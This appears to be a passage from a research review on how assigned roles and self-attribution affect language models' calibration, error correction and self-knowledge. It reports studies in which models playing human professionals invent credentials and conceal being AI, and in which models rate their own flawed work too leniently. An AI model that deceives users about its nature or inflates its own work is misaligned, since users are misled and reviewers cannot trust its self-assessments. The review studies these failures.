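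A wrong answer may also make the next one worse. According to Marks and colleagues, some attacks on chat models work because a reply that begins by agreeing to a harmful request will most plausibly continue by complying. By the same logic, a false statement earlier in a conversation is evidence that the Assistant believes it, and a character known for consistency would go on believing it. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out privately that this was correct, answered "No", and then contradicted itself and apologised. The user got the right answer because the model did not stick to its first one.

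One objection to this worry is that many assistants give in too easily. A model that retracts correct answers whenever a user objects would be more honest if it were a little firmer.

### What each view predicts

The table sets out what should happen on each view if a developer gives a model a new identity without adding facts or changing how training scores its answers. The entries are inferences from the arguments of Marks and colleagues and Askell and colleagues, who do not make predictions this specific. When a user challenges their answers, a secure character and a stubborn one should both keep more of the correct ones, but the secure character should retract wrong answers and the stubborn one should defend them.

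| View | Accuracy when made to answer | Discrimination | Stated confidence | Acknowledgment of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training selects a careful character | Little change, unless the character is one who would know less | Better where people's doubts match the model's errors, little change elsewhere | Lower wherever a careful person would be unsure | More wrong answers retracted, mainly errors a careful person would notice |
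| A settled identity removes the effects of fear | Little change | Better only if pressure had kept the model from using its internal confidence | Closer to internal confidence, above all under pressure | More wrong answers retracted and fewer right ones |
| An accurate self-model gives reasons for doubt | Little change, or a gain if the model checks its weak points | Better across types of question, such as rare facts or recent events | Lower on those types, unchanged on others | More retractions of errors typical of language models |
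| Knowledge and rewards decide, and identity adds nothing | No change | No change | No change until the scoring changes | No change until the scoring changes |
| A confident or consistent character defends its errors | Little change | Worse in stated confidence, as more answers crowd near the top | Higher for right and wrong answers alike | Fewer retractions of both wrong and right answers |

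## Experiments that assign a model a role in the prompt

The easiest way to test these predictions is to assign a model a role in its prompt and see whether its honesty changes. The weights stay the same, so any change can't come from the model having learned new facts. But a role is also an instruction. A model playing an anxious person may state low confidence because anxious people do, even if its internal confidence hasn't fallen.

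### Confident and cautious roles

In an early test, Xiong and colleagues put either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" at the start of a prompt. The rest of the prompt asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT to reason step by step, answer a question and state its confidence. The role made almost no difference. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one, so the cautious role was, if anything, slightly worse calibrated. The AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.568 for the confident role and 0.595 for the cautious one. Both are close to chance, and Xiong and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

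In the confident role, the model was right 71% of the time. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, as models in the study usually were, its average stated confidence was about 98%. Most of the confidence values in the study were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. One adjective may be too weak to change this pattern. The result is evidence that the word "cautious" alone does not make a model cautious, but a fuller description of a character might have an effect.

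### Roles and accuracy

A role could also affect calibration by changing how many answers are right. A model in the role of a lawyer, for example, would plausibly do better on legal questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The roles included occupations, such as software engineer, and relationships, such as mother. A later revision of the paper covers nine models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

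No role significantly improved accuracy over having no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, especially in Llama 3 70B. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't. Roles that described the model truthfully, such as "AI language model", did slightly worse as a group than roles from work and school. So reminding a model what it is doesn't seem to help it find the right answer. But the argument from an accurate self-model is mainly that it would help a model doubt the answers it is likely to get wrong, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure confidence.

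Roles did change individual answers. When Zheng and colleagues used hindsight to pick the best role for each question, accuracy rose considerably, but their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than picking at random. With 162 roles and four options, some role will often give the right answer by luck. The model was probably unsure of the answers that changed from role to role. If so, disagreement between roles would be a sign of uncertainty, as Xiong and colleagues found for disagreement among repeated answers to the same question. On school arithmetic, agreement among five answers from GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the confidence the model stated with a single answer.

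If a model's accuracy barely depends on its role, but its average stated confidence on the same questions differs between two roles, it can't be well calibrated in both. In at least one role, its stated confidence fits the character better than it fits the accuracy of its answers.

### Experts and laypeople

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for differences of this kind. The roles were an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school level up to GPQA, a set of very hard questions written by people who hold or are studying for a PhD. In one prompt, the model answered ten questions in its role. In a separate prompt, it estimated how many of the ten would be answered correctly, without answering them.

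Accuracy was similar in all the roles, but all three models gave higher estimates for experts and lower ones for laymen. Xu and colleagues compare each role with the model's estimate for itself:

$$(C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Here $C$ is the estimated share of right answers and $A$ is the actual share. When accuracy is the same with and without the role, the formula reduces to $C_{\text{role}} - C_{\text{self}}$, the change in the estimate. It was positive for the expert and negative for the layman in every model. For the randomly chosen person it was negative in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and near zero in Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper shows the sizes of these shifts only in charts.

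This result is less interesting than it looks, because the prompts have the model estimate someone else's score. The model answers the questions in the role of a layman, but for the estimate it predicts how many questions a person called A, described as a layman in the subject, can answer. The low estimate is probably right for A, since few laymen could answer PhD-level chemistry questions. It is wrong only as a prediction of the model's own score, because a model in the role of a layman answers about as well as usual. So the experiment shows that models predict lower scores for laymen and don't reproduce a layman's ignorance when they play one, but it doesn't show that the role changed the model's confidence in itself.

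Xu and colleagues did ask for first-person estimates in another experiment, where the prompt gave the model a race, gender and age group and asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in all of these roles, and by more in female roles than in male ones. GPT-4o's estimates varied little. Accuracy again hardly changed, so the shifts in estimates seem to come from stereotypes about the character. The results for race are hard to use because the paper's introduction describes Asian roles as more confident than others, while its results section reports that Llama 3 70B underestimated its score most in those roles.

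These experiments measured only the model's overall level of confidence. A model's estimate that seven of its ten answers are correct doesn't identify the three it doubts, so it can't show whether a role helps the model tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

The way an experimenter asks for confidence can also greatly change the confidence a model reports, even when the prompt assigns no role. On 100 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA test, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 87% when it gave an answer and a confidence together, and 31% of its answers were right. When it estimated its score without answering, the estimate averaged 25%, which was 62 points lower, and it got 36% right. On a set of easier questions, the same change of format lowered average confidence by only about 2 points.

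### Personality traits

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed data on roles and confidence. Five models rated how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3, and a rating counted as right if it matched a human assessor's. Ten prompts each assigned the model a role by describing a person very high or very low in one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), a standard model in psychology. An eleventh condition had no role. After each rating, the same model in the same role stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The passages, about 15,500 in all, came from three collections.

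Chen and colleagues score confidence as follows, where $\bar p_{\text{right}}$ is the average confidence in right answers and $\bar p_{\text{wrong}}$ the average confidence in wrong ones:

$$R_U = \bar p_{\text{right}}, \qquad R_O = 1 - \bar p_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

$R_U$ is high when the model's confidence in its right answers is high, and $R_O$ is high when its confidence in its wrong answers is low. The harmonic mean of rewards (HMR) combines the two. The gap $\bar p_{\text{right}} - \bar p_{\text{wrong}}$, which equals $R_O + R_U - 1$, is a more useful measure of discrimination. The table gives some of the results, all from the simpler of two rating prompts. The collections include TREC 2020 and LLMJudge.

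| Model and collection | Role | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TREC 2020 | None | 97.4 | 88.5 | 8.9 | 0.206 |
| | High neuroticism | 94.5 | 77.8 | 16.7 | 0.360 |
| | Low neuroticism | 98.2 | 91.7 | 6.5 | 0.153 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 95.3 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V3, TREC 2020 | None | 96.0 | 86.4 | 9.6 | 0.238 |
| | High neuroticism | 96.3 | 86.9 | 9.4 | 0.230 |
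| | Low conscientiousness | 95.5 | 84.6 | 10.9 | 0.266 |
| Llama 3 70B, TREC 2020 | None | 94.6 | 73.4 | 21.2 | 0.415 |
| | High conscientiousness | 96.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 | 0.331 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 92.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LLMJudge | None | 86.7 | 76.0 | 10.7 | 0.376 |
| | High neuroticism | 37.5 | 55.9 | −18.4 | 0.406 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 74.9 | 69.2 | 5.7 | 0.437 |

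In GPT-4o, the neurotic role lowered confidence in wrong answers by about 11 points and in right answers by only 3. A role that only made the model less confident overall would have lowered both by about the same amount. This is the best sign in these studies that a role can do more than change a model's overall confidence.

It is not proof, however. Suppose a model only states confidence levels of 90% or 100%. If a role makes it replace every 90% with 75%, the gap widens, but the model ranks its answers exactly as before, so the AUROC stays the same. Chen and colleagues do not report AUROC. The role also changed some of the ratings, so the sets of right and wrong answers differ between conditions.

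The effect is also unreliable. The neurotic role hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's confidence. On LLMJudge, it made GPT-4o-mini more confident when wrong than when right. The HMR still rose from 0.376 to 0.406, because the lower confidence in wrong answers outweighed the sharp drop in confidence in right ones. A better HMR therefore doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. On TREC 2020, the same role widened GPT-4o-mini's confidence gap between right and wrong answers from 17.3 to 24.3 points, so the reversal may be specific to one collection and prompt.

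Assigning a role low in conscientiousness improved the HMR in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection. This is evidence against the view that careful characters hedge. The conscientious role, described as meticulous and reliable, raised Llama 3 70B's confidence in wrong answers by almost 7 points. The careless role, described as putting things off and forgetting them, lowered it. Perhaps the models associate thoroughness with being right, and so state the confidence that would be justified for a thorough person. That confidence was not justified for Llama 3 70B, whose agreement with the human assessors beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.230 to 0.202 in the conscientious role.

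When the roles differed in neuroticism, GPT-4o was less overconfident in the anxious role than with no role, and more overconfident in the calm one. This also seems to count against the view that a settled character is more honest, but the prompts partly determined the result. The anxious role's prompt called for fears, doubts and self-criticism, while the calm role's included an instruction to convey confidence, so a model could produce these results just by following instructions. A fairer test would describe how the character feels about failure without specifying how sure it should sound.

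Psychologists have linked neuroticism to underconfidence and extraversion to overconfidence. The neurotic role lowered confidence in most models, but Llama 3 70B was the only model in which the extraverted role was clearly worse at limiting overconfidence. The models therefore reproduce some of what people believe or write about personality, but not consistently enough for a developer to predict a role's effect from the psychology literature.

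Unlike in the MMLU experiments, one role helped consistently. Every model agreed more with the human assessors when it was assigned a blunt, sceptical character with low agreeableness. GPT-4o's kappa on TREC 2020 rose from 0.364 to 0.391. Rating relevance involves deciding how strict to be, and Chen and colleagues suggest that models rate too generously because training rewards them for pleasing people. A harsher role can correct that without adding to the model's knowledge. An MMLU question offers less room for this kind of improvement, because being stricter doesn't help a model recall a fact.

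Chen and colleagues also tested whether the differences between roles were informative by training a classifier to predict the human ratings from the model's ratings and confidence scores in all eleven conditions. On a fresh collection, GPT-4o-mini's combined outputs reached a kappa of 0.371, compared with 0.343 for its best single role. Without the confidence scores, the classifier reached 0.347. So confidence scores from several roles helped, even though no single role was well calibrated. But the classifier had the advantage of training on human ratings for 10% of the passages. The personalities may also have been unnecessary, since eleven neutral rewordings of the prompt might have worked as well.

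### Invented credentials

Users also judge how far to trust an answer by asking where its expertise comes from. *When Models Fabricate Credentials* (Diep, 2025) put that question to sixteen open-weight models. In the main test, each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. For comparison, it also answered as an AI assistant and with no role. The system prompts for the professions gave the model a human career, such as 25 years as a surgeon, but didn't say what to do if a user asked about it.

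Each conversation contained the same four questions in the same order: how the model acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what the limits of its knowledge were, and how it knew that its explanations of itself were true. Fifty conversations for each model and role produced 19,200 answers. Another model classified each answer by whether it gave any sign of coming from an AI, such as a mention of training data. Diep checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 95.5% of them.

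| Role | Source of expertise | Ability to reason | Limits of knowledge | Truth of explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| AI assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 30% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 5% | 39% | 40% | 53% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 3% | 29% | 30% | 45% | 26.7% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3% | 27% | 27% | 39% | 24.1% |

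The paper reports two different sets of disclosure rates for the first question. Its text gives 35.2% for the financial adviser and 3.6% for the neurosurgeon, while its tables give 30.2% and 3.1%. The table figures are probably correct, because the rates they imply for the four questions average to the overall rate for each role. In both sets, the adviser disclosed almost ten times as often as the neurosurgeon.

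The question about the limits of knowledge, the one closest to this report's subject, led to almost no new disclosures. About 73% of the answers given in the neurosurgeon role gave no sign of coming from an AI. A patient who asks this "surgeon" what it doesn't know therefore usually doesn't learn the most important limit, which is that it has never examined anyone.

A model that discloses it is an AI may still describe its knowledge inaccurately. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, playing a financial adviser, immediately explained that it was not human and had learned from textbooks and regulatory guidelines. It then added, "I stay current with market trends", which a model answering from fixed weights cannot do. Diep's measure counts this answer as a success because it records only whether the model discloses that it is an AI.

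Disclosure rates varied even more between models than between roles. Averaged over the four professions, DeepSeek-V3 disclosed in 73.6% of its answers, Qwen3-235B in 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 70.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 4.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 2.8%. Two models trained to reason at length before answering disclosed much less often than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 24.1% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 18.0%, about 56 points below DeepSeek-V3. The paper gives this gap as 40 points in one passage, which doesn't match the two models' rates. Reasoning can't fully explain the lower rates, since GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model too. The newest of the sixteen models dates from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

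Diep argues that the choice of model matters far more than its size. Adding each model's identity to a statistical model of disclosure improved the fit by 0.375 on an adjusted scale, while adding size improved it by only 0.012. This comparison favours identity because every model has just one size, so a separate term for each model can capture whatever size explains and other differences too. The rank correlation between size and disclosure was 0.26 and not statistically significant, but with only sixteen models, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

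The same model could also be open in one profession and deceptive in another. Google's Gemma 3 4B disclosed 68 points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. Diep suggests that models may learn to be open in financial settings because financial texts contain many legally required disclosures. If that is right, the openness depends on the setting and would be hard to explain as a general trait of honesty.

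### Permission to be honest

Diep then added a sentence or phrase to the neurosurgeon's prompt. In this experiment, the disclosure rate was 23.7% with the original prompt. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 28.3%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 65.8%. Telling the model that it was role-playing a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 13.7%.

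Individual models varied widely around these averages. The sentence about the model's true nature raised Mistral Small 3.2's disclosure rate from 0.5% to 90%, left both Gemma models almost unchanged, and lowered Llama 4 Scout's rate from 13% to 5%. The general appeal to honesty raised disclosure by 44 points in Qwen3-235B and lowered it by 14 points in Microsoft's phi-4.

Most of the models evidently could disclose that they were AIs but usually didn't. Diep thinks models are trained to be honest about being an AI by default, and that a professional role suppresses this. A simpler explanation is that the models follow whatever instructions they have. Diep replies that such models should have disclosed nearly every time they had permission, and also responded to the appeal for honesty.

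This reply is not decisive, because a question about how someone acquired their expertise is not obviously about their "true nature". A model could follow the permission exactly and still describe medical school. The appeal to honesty is also ambiguous, since an honest neurosurgeon who is asked about her training talks about her residency. A model that took the appeal as part of the character would go on inventing a career. The effect of the word "roleplaying" fits this reading too, since the word makes clear that the developer wants a performance.

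A model that is only playing a role can still mislead users, because they don't see the system prompt. The developer who wrote the prompt bears much of the responsibility. But a model's default honesty gives users little protection if assigning it a profession is enough to end that honesty. This suggests that a prompt that assigns a profession should also include instructions for what to do when a user asks about it, and that the developer should test the model in that profession.

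### The character's ignorance and the model's

When a model playing a medieval farmer says it has never heard of a virus, the ignorance is part of the character, and a player in a historical game would want it. But when a model playing a neurosurgeon makes up a drug dose, the confident tone suits the character only because a real surgeon would know the dose or look it up, while the model is guessing.

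Most measures of honesty don't distinguish a model that lacks an answer from one playing a character who lacks it. If a model playing a farmer says "I don't know" when asked about viruses, the response counts as an abstention even though the model would have answered correctly out of character, so playing the role faithfully lowers abstention precision. A model that breaks character to explain viruses scores higher on knowledge and lower on role-play, but neither score measures whether it can tell what it knows.

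Even good discrimination between right and wrong answers can come from the character the model is playing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model plays a layman and answers 100 questions. The network gets 25 of 30 everyday questions right and 35 of 70 specialist ones. If the model states 90% confidence on every everyday question and 20% on every specialist one, its AUROC is 0.65, even though its stated confidence is based only on its idea of what laymen know. This is better than chance because questions that are easy for people are often easy for the network too. To test whether the model was using its internal confidence, an experimenter would have to measure discrimination separately within the everyday and specialist questions. In this example, the AUROC within each group is 0.5, which is chance.

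Comparing each role with the same model when it has no assigned role provides a useful baseline, but it doesn't guarantee that the no-role answers are sincere reports. On the persona selection account, the default Assistant is also a character, and the confidence it states may be the network's prediction of what an assistant would say. The narrow range of confidence values that Xiong and colleagues found in models without a special role would be consistent with this explanation.

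A better experiment would keep the answers fixed. Chen and colleagues propose having the anxious and careless roles rate their confidence in answers the model gave in other conditions, including the one with no role. Any difference in AUROC would then come from the ratings alone. The experimenter could also keep the role and ask for both the character's confidence and the model's own. If the anxious role lowered only the character's rating, the effect would be acting. If it lowered both, the role might have changed how the model judges its answers, or the model might still be in character when it gives its own rating. Measuring activations during role-play could help separate these two explanations, because the measurements don't rely on what the model reports in character.

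## Experiments that compare a model's own answers with someone else's

Some experiments hold the answer fixed and change only whose answer it appears to be. If a model trusts an answer more, or corrects it less often, because it treats the answer as its own, at least one part of its self-concept affects how it handles errors. Other experiments test whether a model can predict its own behaviour and mistakes better than another model can predict them. If it can't, the model has little private information on which to base a self-concept.

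### Letting a model see its first answer

People remember the answers they have just given, so psychologists can't easily measure how much that memory affects later confidence. A language model's record of a conversation is text that an experimenter can edit. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, edited this record to test Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then gave advice from an invented language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed, or gave no answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half. Gemma then gave a final answer. The experimenters measured its confidence from its output probabilities,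 so the results concern internal confidence and not what Gemma would have told a user.

Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing an answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If it has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should have afterwards:

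$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 63% and keep the answer when an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes. A drop that large would take the model in this example to 37% and make it switch answers.

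The table compares the confidence of two Gemma models with the Bayesian ideal. Positive numbers mean overconfidence in the first answer, and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Advice | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 12B, answer visible | Gemma 3 27B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 27B, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
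| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 | −0.34 | +0.01 |

Gemma's bias toward its own answer makes it overconfident when nobody objects. When somebody does, the same bias brings its confidence closer to the ideal, because it roughly cancels Gemma's tendency to overreact to objections. This somewhat supports the view that an assistant that gives in too easily would be more honest if it were firmer. But the scores are signed averages, so overconfidence on some questions can hide underconfidence on others.

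The balance differs between models. Without advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and 0.7% when it could see them. When the advice disagreed with its answer, though, it changed 83.8% of visible answers, almost as many as the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments on Gemma 3 12B to find the cause of the bias. They found evidence against the explanation that Gemma was simply copying the answer it saw. When they inserted a wrong answer to a trivial question (which of two numbers is even) as Gemma's own, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The bias was also about as large for questions about made-up cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, which is evidence against the explanation that text in the conversation outweighs facts stored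 in the weights.

The third experiment bears most directly on self-concept. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, against 31.3% with the answer hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma keeps its own answers to stay consistent with itself. This is good evidence, but the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning could explain some of the difference. A cleaner control would have included it in both prompts.

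### Errors in a model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured correction instead of confidence. Each test item paired a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one version the error was in the user's message. In the other, Tsui placed the same error in the model's own reply and let the model go on writing. The "blind spot" is the share of successful corrections that disappears when the error moves:

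$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. The models corrected many of these errors when the user made them, so they had the knowledge to do so. The table gives the share of items the models answered correctly.

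| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths with planted errors (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Maths with errors made by language models (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Anthropic's models had a smaller but still large blind spot, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own reply.

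Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, as the last column shows. But every item in these tests contains an error, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. A developer would need to know that before adding it to every reply.

The blind spot also matters much less for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the other mistakes, regardless of where those appeared. Tsui describes the 64.5% figure as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often deployed models fail.

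Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example answer contains no words that can introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on the first kind of data has seen very few examples of an assistant correcting itself. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets cut its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

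Part of that 76% is an artefact of the ratio, because Llama also corrected fewer of the errors in users' messages after the training (55.6% on the school maths test, down from 65.2%), which makes the blind spot look smaller. But most of the gain is real, since Llama corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Tsui got this result by training on worked solutions to problems, without describing a new identity or character.

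### Position or authorship

When Tsui moves an error from the user's message to the model's reply, the apparent author changes, but so does the error's position, and the model has to continue a reply instead of starting one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary these factors separately and claims only that the "conversational role" of the text matters. A network with no representation of itself could show the same blind spot if it had learned that assistants' replies rarely contain corrections.

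*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of where a piece of work appears, who the prompt says wrote it, and who actually wrote it. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote patches for software problems and rated their correctness, which was then checked against the software's own tests. When a patch was presented in a user's message in a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings distinguished right patches from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The same model rated the same kind of work in each case, so an inability to see its own mistakes can't explain the drop. The ratings rose most for wrong patches, so the bias made GPT-5 worse at telling right patches from wrong ones and did not just shift its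 threshold for admitting an error.

Who actually wrote the patches also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the format presented them as its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own work. Telling models who wrote a patch had little effect. In a related test where models rated a patch's risk out of ten, saying that they or another model had written it typically moved the average rating by less than half a point.

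This result may be compatible with the experiment in which telling Gemma that another model had written an answer removed its attachment to that answer. The two appear to conflict, but the experimenters changed the stated author in different places.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Stated author of a visible answer | The answer, apparently still in the model's own turn | Attachment disappears when the prompt names another model |
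| Khullar and colleagues | Stated author of a patch | The patch, in a user's message | Little change in ratings |
| Khullar and colleagues | Position of a patch | The patch and the model rating it | Higher ratings in the model's own turn, especially for wrong patches |
| Khullar and colleagues | Actual author of a patch | Format that presents the patch as the rater's own | Much weaker effect when another model wrote it |
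| Tsui | Position of an error | The question and the error | Far fewer corrections in the model's own reply |

Perhaps a model treats text in its own turn as its own unless told otherwise, but doesn't become as committed to text in a user's message just because the user says the model wrote it. This is a guess, since the tasks and models differ between experiments. Testing it would require one experiment that uses the same factual questions throughout and varies both where the answer appears and who is said to have written it, with right and wrong answers in every condition.

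If the guess is right, self-attribution affects how readily a model admits an error. But the self-concept involved is only a distinction between the model's text and everyone else's. None of these experiments changed the model's traits or its beliefs about its abilities, so they don't show whether giving a model a modest character would make that distinction matter less.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before asking a model to judge it, a remedy that doesn't depend on what explains the blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the same separation for reviewing documents and code, although it did not measure the blind spot directly. A user can get a more candid second opinion from the same model by pasting its answer into a new chat.

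### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether models have private knowledge of themselves. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model still predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. This advantage, usually called privileged access, appeared mostly on simple tasks and did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones.

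A later objection is that a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are. Every model is most like itself, so it would predict itself best even without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. It attributes the advantage to learned concepts, which are the same when a model predicts itself, and says that the results don't demonstrate awareness of its own processing. This distinction matters less for honesty than for theories of introspection, because a reliable advantage would be useful whatever its source.

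Results from 2026 conflict on whether the advantage is reliable. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this less directly, by giving outside models an explanation of a model's answer and having them predict that model's behaviour in other cases. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. Access to the model's written reasoning could account for some of this advantage, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering.

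By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of the models' own past behaviour, and the models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the same models from the same records, reached 0.28. Sonnet may have been better at analysing the records than some of the models it was judging. But models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, which is harder to explain if they have privileged access.

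*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the set-ups it examined, a simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model reporting on itself. A model can pass such a test just by recognising the kind of question.

### Predicting one's own errors

A model can predict its answer to a question by working the answer out, without knowing whether that answer is right. If it has learned a false date for a battle, it can correctly predict that it will give that date and still wrongly judge the date to be right. Evidence that a model can predict its own answers therefore can't settle whether it has privileged knowledge of its errors.

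Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model is better than another model at predicting its own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions would be correct. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the two were about equally good at predicting either model. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen, given the same training, predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy.

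Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be correct about 78% of the time, and this test could easily miss a small advantage for a model judging its own answers. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and without training, but a measure of how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones is more informative here.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters read questions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, and scored the predictions by AUROC. On the full sets of mathematics questions, probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's activations. The same was true of factual questions for two of the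 three models.

This doesn't rule out private information. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign inside one model that it is about to fail usually predicts that the other will fail too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they gave no advantage. A plausible reason is that a hard maths problem is hard for every model, while each model has memorised a somewhat different set of facts.

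The advantage on factual questions is small, about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version that added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside predictor, the three smaller models' advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034. These figures probably overstate the advantage's practical value, because the outside probes were trained on all the questions and learned to rely on signs of the other model's success. Those signs give the wrong prediction on questions where the models disagree.

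If this holds for larger models, a better self-concept can add only a little private information to a model's judgment of which answers to trust, and mainly on questions of factual recall. But a more accurate view of its abilities might still help a model make better use of signals like its internal confidence, even those that another model could supply equally well. GPT-4o left much of its internal confidence unused when deciding whether to abstain.

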